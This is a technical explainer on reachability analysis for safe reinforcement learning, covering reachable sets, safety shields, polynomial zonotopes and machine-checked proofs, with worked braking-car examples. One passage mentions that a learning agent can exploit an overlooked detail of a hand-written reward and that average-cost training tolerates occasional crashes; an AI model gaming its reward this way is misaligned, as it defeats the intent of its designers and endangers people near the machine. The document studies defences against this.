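# Reachability analysis for safe reinforcement learning: polynomial zonotopes and Hamilton-Jacobi multi-time reachability

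## Reachable sets and the problem of keeping a learned controller safe

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach, given its possible starting states and the inputs that may act on it. The system can be a car, a quadrotor or a power grid, and its state is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describe it at one moment. The technique comes from model checking, a branch of computer science that began in the early 1980s with the aim of proving automatically that a system meets its requirements. Work on extending it to systems whose state changes continuously grew in the 1990s, according to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021). Simulation, the usual alternative, follows one course of events at a time, so it can find failures but cannot prove that none exist.

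Engineers also apply reachability analysis to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each state) to increase the expected total reward. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, cites drone racing as a task where reinforcement learning did significantly better than classical control. But the agent learns by random exploration, which conflicts with guaranteeing safety during training, and the finished policy can meet states in operation that never came up in training.

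### The system and the task

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, describe the controlled system by a differential equation:

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state and x′(t) its rate of change. The control input u(t), the agent's action, must stay in a set U that reflects the limits of motors or brakes. The process noise w(t) is an unknown disturbance, such as wind, that can take any value in a bounded set W. The function f must be Lipschitz continuous, which limits its steepness, so that a starting state and the two input signals determine a single trajectory. Sensors add a measurement error from another bounded set, V, so a measurement only places the true state within a small region around the measured one.

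This setup assigns no probabilities to the noise or the error. A safety claim must hold for every value in W and V, and it is only as reliable as those bounds. Engineers can choose W by conformance checking, which means making the set large enough for the model to reproduce every recorded behavior of the real machine.

The task is a reach-avoid problem, in which the controller must steer the system from its current state to a goal set while keeping it out of one or more unsafe sets, which may move over time. When there is measurement error, the controller must do this for every state consistent with the measurement.

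As a small example, suppose a car is at distance s from a wall and approaches it at speed v. The action is the braking rate b, from 0 to 5 m/s², so s′ = −v and v′ = −b until the car stops. The unsafe set is everything beyond the wall, s < 0, and the goal is to stop close in front of the wall. Without disturbance, a car that brakes fully needs v²/(2·5) meters to stop, which is 2.5 m at 5 m/s, 10 m at 10 m/s, and 40 m at 20 m/s.

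### Why an average gives no guarantee for a single run

The simplest way to teach an agent about the wall is to subtract points for a crash. Suppose braking late earns 1 point per run by saving time, a crash loses 100 points, and late braking with imprecise sensors ends in a crash once in 200 runs. The expected gain is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5 points per run, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will brake late and sometimes hit the wall. A larger penalty lowers the crash rate the agent will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, and that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in unfamiliar states.

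Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the reward by assigning a cost to each unsafe event and requiring the expected total cost of a run to stay within a budget d. This too is a condition on the average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 runs and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget.

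Their measurements support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, using 100 runs for each trained policy. The worst tenth of the runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the result reflects poor optimization as much as a poor criterion. The clearest case is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which met the budget on one task with a mean cost of 19, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

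A cost budget of zero would close the gap in principle. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out violations, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) builds on this idea. However, a learner can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs, so it is difficult to know that the true value is zero. Even a formal guarantee may not cover a single run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its policies satisfy their cost constraint with high probability throughout learning, but that constraint still applies to the expected cost.

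Guaranteeing safety on every run requires a model of the system and a condition that holds throughout the run. Krasowski considers it infeasible for many autonomous vehicles to verify the finished policy offline for all admissible states, because there are too many states to cover and every policy update would require a new proof. Online verification instead determines, at each time step, which actions are safe from the current state only.

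### Forward and backward reachability

The *forward reachable set* at time t contains every state the system can be in at exactly that time, starting from given initial states and under the allowed inputs and disturbances. The *forward reachable tube* over a time interval contains every state the system can be in at some time during that interval. Usage varies, and Althoff and colleagues call both reachable sets.

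The forward reachable set contains the states that the car's possible actions can lead to. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s, and brakes at a constant rate b for 2 s. After t seconds, its distance from the wall is 20 − 10t + bt²/2 and its speed is 10 − bt. At t = 2, the distance is 2b and the speed is 10 − 2b. For b from 0 to 5 m/s², the forward reachable set at 2 s is a line segment in the plane of distance and speed, from (0 m, 10 m/s) to (10 m, 0 m/s). Each point on the segment corresponds to one action, and none lies beyond the wall, so each of these actions is safe for the next 2 s.

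Some of them still make a crash unavoidable. Braking at 1 m/s² leaves the car 2 m from the wall at 8 m/s, where it would need 6.4 m to stop. To rule out such actions, we must also answer the backward question of which states still allow the car to avoid a crash. Full braking is the best the car can do, so it can avoid a crash from every state with s ≥ v²/10. The remaining states, with s < v²/10, form the *backward reachable tube* of the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the car cannot avoid entering that set. Combining the forward and backward answers shows that braking at rate b for two seconds and then braking fully avoids the wall if 2b ≥ (10 − 2b)²/10, which holds from about b = 1.9 m/s² upward.

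A backward tube also has a time horizon. In one second of full braking from 10 m/s, the car covers 7.5 m, so at that speed the one-second tube contains only distances below 7.5 m. A car 9 m away is outside this tube but still crashes after 1.4 s. The car takes 2 s to stop, so the boundary reaches 10 m at a 2 s horizon and stops growing.

The difference between a set and a tube matters when a trajectory can pass through an unsafe region. Suppose the wall is replaced by a barrier 1 m thick, and the car starts 5 m in front of it at 10 m/s. After exactly 1 s, the car is 2.5 to 5 m past the front of the barrier, depending on how hard it brakes. The reachable set at that time does not touch the barrier, although every trajectory has gone through it.

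Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* shows what each of these objects can be used to prove. Forward and backward tubes work equally well for showing that a system is safe for *all* inputs, and so do sets if they are checked at every time up to the horizon. For showing that *some* safe input exists, only the backward tube of states that cannot avoid the danger always gives the right answer. The forward tube of states that the system must reach whatever the input cannot establish whether such an input exists. An unsafe state can lie outside that tube because some input avoids it, but the same input may lead to a different unsafe state.

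Despite this result, forward methods still work for controllers, even though a controller chooses its input, because they fix the action first. Only the disturbance then remains free, and a forward tube can prove a claim about all disturbances.

### Which way an approximation may err

Exact reachable sets are rarely available. For many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Althoff and colleagues therefore treat approximation as the normal case and require each approximation either to contain the true set (an over-approximation) or to lie inside it (an under-approximation).

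Suppose a car braking from 10 m/s cannot avoid hitting a wall less than 10 m away. If a computation puts the edge of this unavoidable-crash region at 10.5 m, the controller gives up half a meter of usable road, but if it puts the edge at 9.5 m, the controller accepts states from which the car will hit the wall. The backward tube of an unsafe set must therefore be an over-approximation, and so must a forward tube used to check that the car avoids the unsafe set. For a goal, such as stopping in a parking zone, the set of states from which the car can certainly succeed must be an under-approximation, or it will include states from which it can fail. These approximations can make the controller conservative, meaning that it rejects actions or states that are in fact safe.

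### "There is an action" and "for every disturbance"

When a system has process noise, a safety claim quantifies over both actions and disturbances, and the order of the quantifiers matters. Take a system with a single step, x = u + w, where the action u and the disturbance w are each either −1 or +1 and the goal is x = 0. For every disturbance there is an action that reaches the goal, u = −w, but no single action reaches it for every disturbance. The first statement is weaker because it assumes that the controller observes w before choosing u.

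*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) assumes that, in practice, a controller commits to an input at the start of each time step, and the disturbance can then vary freely within W until the step ends. A state is unsafe if for every input there is a disturbance that leads into the unsafe set, and it can reach the goal if there is an input that leads there for every disturbance. The paper names its sets after the order of the quantifiers because earlier papers defined "minimal" and "maximal" in conflicting ways.

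The Hamilton-Jacobi literature treats control and disturbance as two players in a game. In Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, the disturbance player may respond to the controller's present input but not to its future ones. That is a small advantage over what a real disturbance has, and Mitchell and colleagues grant it deliberately, since it can only enlarge the unsafe set. According to the CMU Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, the advantage matters only when the effects of control and disturbance on the motion are not separable. (In the one-step example they are separable and the order still matters, but there neither side can revise its choice from one instant to the next.)

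### Masking, replacement and projection

A safety shield is a component between the agent and the machine that checks each proposed action and changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Control engineers also call it a safety filter, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) stresses that such filters work independently of the policy. A shield can therefore be added to any learned controller, however it was trained.

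Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a function that returns 1 for an action it has verified as safe and 0 for all others. Because of the approximations described above, the verified actions are a subset of the truly safe ones. The system stays safe until the end of the run if it starts in a state with at least one verified action and every verified action leads only to states that also have one. The survey found 47 papers that give hard guarantees of this kind and sorted them by how they handle unverified actions.

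Suppose the car is 12.5 m from the wall, moving toward it at 10 m/s, and brakes at a constant rate until it stops. It must brake at 100/(2·12.5) = 4 m/s² or more, so the safe actions range from 4 to 5 m/s². Suppose also that an unprotected agent would brake at 3 m/s².

*Action masking* removes the unsafe choices beforehand, so the agent can pick only from the range 4 to 5. Fulton and Platzer (2018) did this for adaptive cruise control, using a theorem prover to establish which of a finite number of actions are safe. Continuous actions are harder to mask because the shield needs the whole safe set in a usable form. Krasowski and colleagues propose a continuous version that requires the safe actions to form a box with the same center as the full action range. Even the interval from 4 to 5 within 0 to 5 does not meet this condition.

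*Action replacement* lets the agent propose 3, then substitutes a verified action, either from a fallback controller (here, full braking at 5) or by a random draw from the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues put the Hamilton-Jacobi shields of Akametalu (2014) and Fisac (2019) in this category. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a similar Hamilton-Jacobi safety controller, in which a quadrotor ran reinforcement learning in flight without crashing and backed away from a strong disturbance.

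*Action projection* picks the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed. In the car example, that action is 4. Kochdumper and colleagues chose projection because a replacement action can differ so much from what the agent proposed that the agent never completes its task. Their shield encloses future states in polynomial zonotopes, sets that can be non-convex, and finds the closest safe action by numerical optimization.

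### Two research traditions

Set propagation starts with the set of initial states and moves the whole set forward through the dynamics step by step, as an ordinary solver does with a single point. It over-approximates the reachable set by design. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed the approach for nonlinear systems, alongside Goran Frehse and Antoine Girard in France and others.

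Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually work backward from a target. They compute a value function whose sign at each state and time indicates whether the state belongs to the reachable tube. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin gave the approach its standard time-dependent form in 2005, and Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, extended it to reach-avoid problems with nonlinear dynamics and competing inputs. The method handles sets of any shape and accounts for an opposing disturbance. However, the solution is computed on a grid over the state space, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that the numerical schemes of the time could not guarantee which side of the true boundary the computed boundary would fall on.

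Wetzlinger and Althoff use set propagation to compute backward reachable sets for linear systems with well over a hundred state variables, so the direction of time does not strictly separate the two approaches.

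## How polynomial zonotopes enclose the future states of a nonlinear system

A reachable set usually contains infinitely many states, so set propagation must describe it with finitely many numbers that are easy to update at every time step. Zonotopes do this for linear systems, and polynomial zonotopes extend them to nonlinear systems.

### Zonotopes and linear systems

A zonotope consists of a center c plus generator vectors g₁ to g_p, each weighted by a factor between −1 and 1:

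Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : every α_i in [−1, 1] }

The zonotope with center (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a square with sides of length 2. Adding a third generator, (1, 1), extends the square along its diagonal into a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its center and convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Two operations on zonotopes take especially little computation. To apply a linear map, the computer multiplies the center and each generator by a matrix. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. To form it for two zonotopes, the computer adds the centers and puts the generators in one list, so the sum of a zonotope with ten generators and one with five has fifteen. Descriptions by faces or corners grow much faster. A zonotope with 20 generators in five dimensions can have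 thousands of faces, but the computer stores only 21 vectors.

Computing the reachable set of a linear system takes little more than linear maps and Minkowski sums. If x′ = Ax + w, the state after a time step Δt is e^(AΔt)·x(0), a linear map of the starting state, plus the accumulated effect of the process noise w. The reachable set is therefore the Minkowski sum of a linear map of the starting set and a set representing the effect of the noise. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) reports that such methods could already verify linear systems with more than 1,000 state variables.

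### Why nonlinear dynamics bend the set

The system x₁′ = 0, x₂′ = x₁² starts with x₁ anywhere between −1 and 1 and x₂ at 0. After one second, x₁ has not changed and x₂ equals x₁², so the reachable set is a piece of a parabola, although the starting set was a straight line segment.

Any convex set that contains this curve also contains the region between the curve and the line joining its ends. The point (0, 0.5) lies in that region, but the system cannot reach it. If an obstacle were at that point, a safety check based on a convex enclosure would report a collision that cannot happen. Adding generators does not help, because every zonotope is convex.

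Allowing powers of a factor in the formula removes the problem. The set (1, 0)·α + (0, 1)·α² with α in [−1, 1] is exactly the parabola.

### Sparse polynomial zonotopes

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013. The version in use today comes from Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*. It consists of an offset c, a matrix G of dependent generators, a matrix G_I of independent generators, and an exponent matrix E of whole numbers:

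PZ = { c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · α_p^E_pᵢ)·Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ·G_I,ⱼ : every α_k and βⱼ in [−1, 1] }

Column i of E lists the exponent of each factor α_k in the product that multiplies generator Gᵢ. One α can appear in several terms, so changing it changes them all together. Each β appears in only one term, to the first power, so the independent generators form an ordinary zonotope around each point of the dependent part.

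Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the definition with a set in the plane that has offset (4, 4), three dependent generators and one independent generator:

| Generator | Exponents of α₁ and α₂ | Term |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1, 0 | (2, 0)·α₁ |
| (1, 2) | 0, 1 | (1, 2)·α₂ |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | (2, 2)·α₁³α₂ |
| (1, 0) | independent | (1, 0)·β₁ |

The set is not convex. Setting α₁ = α₂ = 1 and β₁ = −1 gives the point (4 + 2 + 1 + 2 − 1, 4 + 0 + 2 + 2) = (8, 8), and setting α₁ = −1, α₂ = 1 and β₁ = −1 gives (0, 4). The point (6, 7) lies on the straight line between these two but is not in the set. A second coordinate of 7 requires α₂(1 + α₁³) = 1.5, so α₁ must be at least about 0.79, and the first coordinate is then at least about 6.59.

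A sparse polynomial zonotope stores generators only for the combinations of factors that occur in the set. Althoff's original version reserved a generator for every combination up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that makes 30,045,015 generators, even if the set needs only one.

Independent generators save computing time. When the algorithm squares a set, it can compute the dependent part exactly, but the number of terms grows quickly. It encloses the terms that involve independent generators in a zonotope, which is faster but less accurate.

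### Conservative polynomialization, step by step

Althoff's conservative polynomialization algorithm produces these sets. In each time step, it replaces the nonlinear function f with a polynomial and adds a set large enough to cover the error.

It begins with a *Taylor expansion*, which approximates f near a chosen point x* by its value, slope and curvature there. For a single state variable,

f(x) = f(x*) + A(x − x*) + ½Q(x − x*)² + remainder,

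where A is the first derivative at x* and Q the second. With several variables, A and Q become matrices, and the input u enters the expansion in the same way as the state. Althoff places x* near the middle of the states that the system will pass through during the step, by moving the center of the current set forward by half a step.

The next step is to *bound the remainder*. For a second-order expansion, the remainder is at most the largest third derivative on the set, times the cube of the distance from x*, divided by 6. For example, the equation of a pendulum contains sin x, whose second-order expansion at x* = 0 is x. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5, the error is at most 0.5³/6, or about 0.021. For angles between −1.5 and 1.5, the bound is 27 times as large, about 0.56.

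The error bound must hold for every state that the system visits during the step, but those states depend on the error. The algorithm therefore starts from the error set of the previous step, enlarges it slightly, and computes which states the system could visit if the error stayed within the enlarged set. It then computes the actual error over those states. If the result fits inside the enlarged set, both the error set and the set of visited states are valid over-approximations. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the error set again and repeats the computation. Kochdumper and Althoff needed one to three rounds per step in their benchmarks.

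The algorithm can now *propagate the set* R(t) to the end of the step:

R(t + Δt) = e^(AΔt)·R(t) ⊞ Γ·V(t) ⊕ D

The term e^(AΔt)·R(t) is the linear motion. V(t) contains the constant and quadratic terms of the expansion, evaluated at the start of the step, and Γ is the matrix that turns a constant push into a displacement over the step. D covers everything else, namely the change in the quadratic terms during the step, any variation of the inputs, and the remainder. The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, and ⊞ denotes *exact addition*, which adds two polynomial zonotopes while treating the factors they share as the same variables.

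Kochdumper (2022), in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates the benefit of exact addition with the system x′ = −x + x² and a single step of one second. The starting set is x = α, with α between −1 and 1. Expanding the system at 0 gives the linear coefficient A = −1 and the quadratic term α². After one second, the linear part has shrunk to 0.368α, and the quadratic term, held at its starting value, contributes 0.632α². Exact addition treats the α in both terms as the same variable, so the sum is 0.368α + 0.632α², which ranges from −0.054 to 1.

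An ordinary zonotope cannot store α², so it uses 0.5 + 0.5γ instead, where γ is a new factor that varies between −1 and 1 independently of α. The sum then ranges from −0.368 to 1 because it includes impossible combinations such as α = −1 with α² = 0.

The interval from −0.054 to 1, which Kochdumper calls exact, is the exact range of the sum, but solving the differential equation shows that the system's true states after one second range from −0.225 to 1. The sum misses some of these states because x² changes during that second. To be valid, the enclosure must include the set D, which the example leaves out. A full second is a long step for this system, and in practice Δt is small enough to keep D small. Kochdumper and Althoff used steps of 0.005 s for one oscillator.

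A safety check also needs an enclosure for the whole interval, since a system can pass through an obstacle between two time points. The algorithm computes a zonotope of all the changes the state can undergo during the step and adds it to R(t). The wider sets from all the steps together enclose the reachable tube. Each new step starts from R(t + Δt) rather than the wider set, so the extra width hardly accumulates.

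Finally, *order reduction* limits the number of generators. Each step adds more, so without a limit the calculation would keep getting slower. The order of a polynomial zonotope is its number of generators divided by the number of state variables. Kochdumper and Althoff recommend a maximum order of 50, which allows 200 generators for a system with four state variables. When the set exceeds the limit, the algorithm encloses the smallest generators in a simpler zonotope, often a box.

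This reduction turns some dependent generators into independent ones, and D adds more independent generators at every step. As the independent part grows, the less accurate treatment applies to more of the set. When the ratio of the independent part's volume to the dependent part's volume passes a threshold, the algorithm encloses the independent generators in a few new ones and gives these their own dependent factors. That step over-approximates too, so a very low threshold can make the result worse.

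### Set splitting and Taylor models

The older method, conservative linearization, stops the Taylor expansion after the linear term and treats the remaining terms as error. This error grows with the square of the set's width, so halving the width reduces the error to about a quarter. When the error becomes too large, the algorithm splits the set and follows the pieces separately. Splitting in each additional direction doubles the number of sets, so splitting in ten directions gives 1,024.

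Althoff compared the methods on a model of aging in mitochondria, with nine state variables and strongly nonlinear equations. Linearization needed its first split after six time steps and ended with 98 sets in parallel. Polynomialization with ordinary zonotopes ended with six sets, so much of the improvement over linearization comes from the better approximation of f. Polynomialization with polynomial zonotopes needed no splits, gave the tightest enclosure and took about a fifteenth of the computing time of linearization. Linearization had one advantage on this model, because a single variable caused most of the error and nearly all the splits were in one direction.

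Althoff computed enclosures without splitting for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system whose motion settles into a repeating cycle. The enclosure grew without limit before completing one cycle when he used ordinary zonotopes, but closed the cycle when he used polynomial zonotopes of degree 2. Kochdumper and Althoff later started from a set with more than three times the area, and only the sparse version, which has no fixed maximum degree, could verify the cycle without splitting.

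Taylor models are the main alternative for representing non-convex sets. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Althoff notes that Taylor models whose variables range over a box can describe exactly the same sets as polynomial zonotopes. The main difference is in the algorithms usually used with them. A Taylor-model tool typically constructs a polynomial for the solution as a function of time and the starting state, by repeatedly inserting an approximate solution into the integral form of the differential equation. It accepts an error interval if repeating this step produces a new interval that fits inside the old one.

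On the Van der Pol oscillator, the Taylor-model tool Flow* was about as accurate as Althoff's method. Althoff wrote that one advantage of polynomialization is that it allows inputs to vary arbitrarily over time. This advantage has since narrowed, because later work cited by Kochdumper extends Taylor models to uncertain inputs.

### Keeping the action's factors in the result

A safety shield must determine which future states each action could lead to. Polynomial zonotopes can preserve this information, because a factor that describes the action at the start can still appear in the reachable set at the end.

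For an action that stays constant over the planning horizon, Kochdumper and colleagues add the control input u to the state and give it a derivative of zero:

x′ = f(x, u, w), u′ = 0

The starting set combines the current state with the set U of all allowed actions. If U is a zonotope, each action corresponds to particular values of U's factors, and the algorithm keeps these factors through every step. One computation therefore covers all allowed actions, and substituting one action's factor values into the result gives an enclosure of the states that action can lead to.

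Not every description of a set preserves this link. Kochdumper gives the example of the interval from −1 to 3, written as a weighted mix of its two ends. The point 2 has the weights 0.25 and 0.75. The function 2x² maps the interval onto the range from 0 to 18. Applying the same weights to the ends of this range gives 0.25·0 + 0.75·18 = 13.5, but the correct value is 2·2² = 8. If we instead write the interval as 1 + 2α, the point 2 has α = 0.5. The function becomes 2(1 + 2α)² = 2 + 8α + 8α², which equals 8 at α = 0.5.

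Kochdumper proves that conservative polynomialization with sparse polynomial zonotopes preserves the link between starting states and reachable states. If particular factor values give a starting state x₀, then inserting the same values into the computed reachable set gives a set that contains every state reachable from x₀.

The proof follows a single starting state x₀ through the algorithm. Each operation on the set, such as a linear map, exact addition, squaring or order reduction, preserves the link, and so does any sequence of them. The algorithm computes the error sets for the whole starting set, and they cover the errors for x₀ because x₀ belongs to that set. One time step therefore preserves the link, and so does any sequence of steps.

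The theorem does not specify how tight the enclosure will be for each action. Order reduction can move a term that depends on the action into the independent part, which makes the enclosure for a given action wider but still valid.

### A worked example

Kochdumper and colleagues use a system small enough to solve by hand:

x₁′ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w₁

x₂′ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

The state starts at (0, 0), the horizon is one second, and the process noise w₁ lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The allowed actions are u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5a₁ and u₂ = 1 + a₂, with a₁ and a₂ between −1 and 1, so u₁ ranges from −1 to 0 and u₂ from 0 to 2.

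For a constant action, x₂ grows at a constant rate, so x₂(t) = (1.7 + u₁u₂)t. Inserting this into the first equation without noise gives x₁′ = 4 + 2u₁(1.7 + u₁u₂)t, and integrating gives x₁(t) = 4t + u₁(1.7 + u₁u₂)t². At t = 1, the exact end state is

x₁ = 4 + 1.7u₁ + u₁²u₂

x₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

We can now replace u₁ and u₂ with their factors. The product u₁u₂ is (−0.5 + 0.5a₁)(1 + a₂), which equals −0.5 + 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₁a₂. The square u₁² is 0.25 − 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₁², which we multiply by 1 + a₂. Collecting the terms gives

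x₁ = 3.4 + 0.35a₁ + 0.25a₂ − 0.5a₁a₂ + 0.25a₁² + 0.25a₁²a₂

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₁a₂

The noise can shift x₁ by at most 0.01 in either direction. The reachable set is therefore a polynomial zonotope already, with one independent generator of length 0.01. The algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues gives

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34a₁ + 0.25a₂ − 0.49a₁a₂ + 0.25a₁² + 0.25a₁²a₂ + 0.1β₁

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₁a₂

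The two formulas for x₂ are identical. In those for x₁, two coefficients differ by 0.01 each, which shifts the result by at most 0.02. With the noise, the true state can be up to 0.03 from the dependent part of the computed set. The independent generator covers deviations of up to 0.1, so the computed set contains every true end state.

| Action (u₁, u₂) | Factors (a₁, a₂) | Exact end state without noise | Computed range of x₁ |
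|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (3.40, 1.2) | 3.30 to 3.50 |
| (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (4.00, 1.7) | 3.88 to 4.08 |
| (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (4.30, −0.3) | 4.20 to 4.40 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (2.30, 1.7) | 2.22 to 2.42 |

The extra width seems to come from how the algorithm handles changes in x₂ during each time step. The rate x₁′ depends on x₂, and the algorithm covers those changes with the set D, whose generators are independent. The Taylor expansion adds no error, since the equations contain only products of two variables and a second-order expansion reproduces them exactly. The rate x₂′ depends only on the action, which is constant, and the result for x₂ has no error.

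An ordinary zonotope would lose most of the information about the action. To enclose the same set, it has to give each of the terms a₁a₂, a₁² and a₁²a₂ a separate new factor. For the action (−0.5, 1), it allows x₁ to range from 2.56 to 4.49 and x₂ from 0.7 to 1.7, whereas the polynomial zonotope gives 3.30 to 3.50 for x₁ and exactly 1.2 for x₂. This precision lets a shield turn the reachable set into a condition on a₁ and a₂.

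### Chebyshev polynomials for wider sets

A Taylor expansion is most accurate at one point, but reachability analysis needs a polynomial that is accurate over a whole set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this difference can matter for neural-network controllers. Many such networks use the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth S-shaped curve. Its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers iπ and −iπ, so a Taylor series around x = 0 converges only up to a distance of π, where the nearest zeros lie. On a set that extends further, raising the degree eventually makes the approximation worse. If the curve is four times as steep, the limit falls to about 0.79.

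Xie and Alanwar keep the polynomial zonotopes and change only the approximating polynomial. They use Chebyshev interpolation, which matches the function at points spread over the whole interval and closer together near its ends. For the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 has a maximum error of 3.46 on the interval from −4 to 4, compared with 0.00044 for the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree. Chebyshev interpolation works for sets of any width, but wider sets need polynomials of higher degree.

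The gain is much smaller for complete control systems. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version could verify starting sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version, with the largest gains for an oscillator controlled by a neural network. Both versions share other sources of over-approximation, which limit the difference. A modest gain can still decide whether a proof succeeds, as it did on two systems where Xie and Alanwar chose starting sets from which the Chebyshev version proved safety and the Taylor version failed.

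If the system's equations are polynomial, the method computes with them directly, without the approximation. The two versions gave identical results in 280 paired runs on such systems, and the worked example above would not benefit either. The guarantees also apply only to discrete-time models. To cover a continuous system, a user would have to add a bound on the time-stepping error and an enclosure of the states between steps.

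### Machine-checked proofs

The guarantees so far assume that the software does the mathematics correctly, but reachability tools work with rounded numbers. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) report in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* that nobody has formally verified a tool that uses zonotopes. They instead check the tool's results with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

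This idea has been applied to robust control invariant sets. From every state in such a set, some action brings the system back into the set at the next sampling time, without leaving the safe region in between. A numerical tool computes a candidate set, and KeYmaera X proves an error bound for an approximate solution of the differential equation. The approximate solution and its error bound give a zonotope that encloses the states one sampling period later. The remaining step is to prove that this zonotope lies inside the candidate set, which is also a zonotope.

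A general proof procedure is too slow for this, so Hellwig and colleagues use a *witness*, a short list of numbers that makes the containment easy to check. Suppose the inner zonotope has center 1 and generator 0.5, so that it covers 0.5 to 1.5, and the outer one has center 0 and generator 2. The inner generator is 0.25 times the outer generator, and the distance between the centers is 0.5 times the outer generator. These two multiples are the witness, and because they add up to 0.75, which is at most 1, the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one. In higher dimensions the witness is a matrix and a vector, which a computer finds by linear programming.

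A fast solver returns rounded numbers, so the multiples will not reproduce the inner generators exactly. The theorem of Hellwig and colleagues therefore allows a small error but requires the multiples to stay slightly further below 1. The theorem prover checks the final inequalities in exact arithmetic.

The demonstrations are less complete than the theory. Hellwig and colleagues tested the method on a point mass and a jet engine model, each with two state variables. In both cases, they checked the last step, zonotope containment, by looking at a plot. Their proof rules have no term for process noise, although both test systems include it. For the point mass, the proven error bound on the speed is far too small to cover the specified disturbance. The containment theorem applies to ordinary zonotopes, so it does not directly certify the polynomial zonotopes that Kochdumper and colleagues use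 in their shield.

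## From the reachable set to a constraint on the action

A polynomial zonotope that keeps the action's factors expresses the future state as a formula in the action. Kochdumper and colleagues combine this formula with an obstacle's description to obtain an inequality in the factors alone. Every action that satisfies the inequality is safe, so an optimizer can search these actions for the one closest to the agent's proposal.

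Other projection methods obtain their constraints from control barrier functions or model predictive control. A control barrier function divides the states into a safe region and a potentially unsafe one, and the filter allows only actions that keep the system in the safe region. This guarantee has no time limit in a static environment, but such a function is often hard to find, especially when obstacles move. Model predictive control needs no such function because it plans a trajectory over a finite horizon. For nonlinear systems, however, it usually cannot include process noise and measurement error directly in the optimization. A reachable set accounts for both. It also covers all actions at once, whereas one earlier shield that Kochdumper and colleagues discuss must recompute the reachable set after every correction.

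### The condition for one obstacle

The obstacle must be a polytope, meaning the set of points x that satisfy a list of linear inequalities A_l·x ≤ b_l, one for each face. A rectangle in the plane has four. The reachable set at time t consists of the points

x = c + G·m(a) + Σⱼ βⱼ·G_I,j

where m(a) lists the products and powers of the action's factors, such as a₁a₂ and a₁². The independent factors βⱼ stand for the process noise and the approximation errors.

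Theorem 1 of Kochdumper and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for safety. An action with factors a between −1 and 1 cannot lead into the obstacle at time t, whatever the noise does, if at least one row l satisfies

A_l·c + A_l·G·m(a) − Σⱼ |A_l·G_I,j| > b_l

The proof starts from the fact that a point lies outside the polytope as soon as it violates one of the inequalities, so A_l·x > b_l for a single l is enough. The second ingredient is the theorem from Kochdumper's thesis that the reachable set preserves the link to the action. Every state that the action can lead to therefore has the form above, with the action's own a and some βⱼ between −1 and 1. Multiplying by A_l gives

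A_l·x = A_l·c + A_l·G·m(a) + Σⱼ βⱼ·(A_l·G_I,j)

Each βⱼ appears in only one term, so the terms can all take their lowest values, −|A_l·G_I,j|, at the same time. If the total still exceeds b_l in this worst case, every state the action can lead to violates row l and so lies outside the obstacle.

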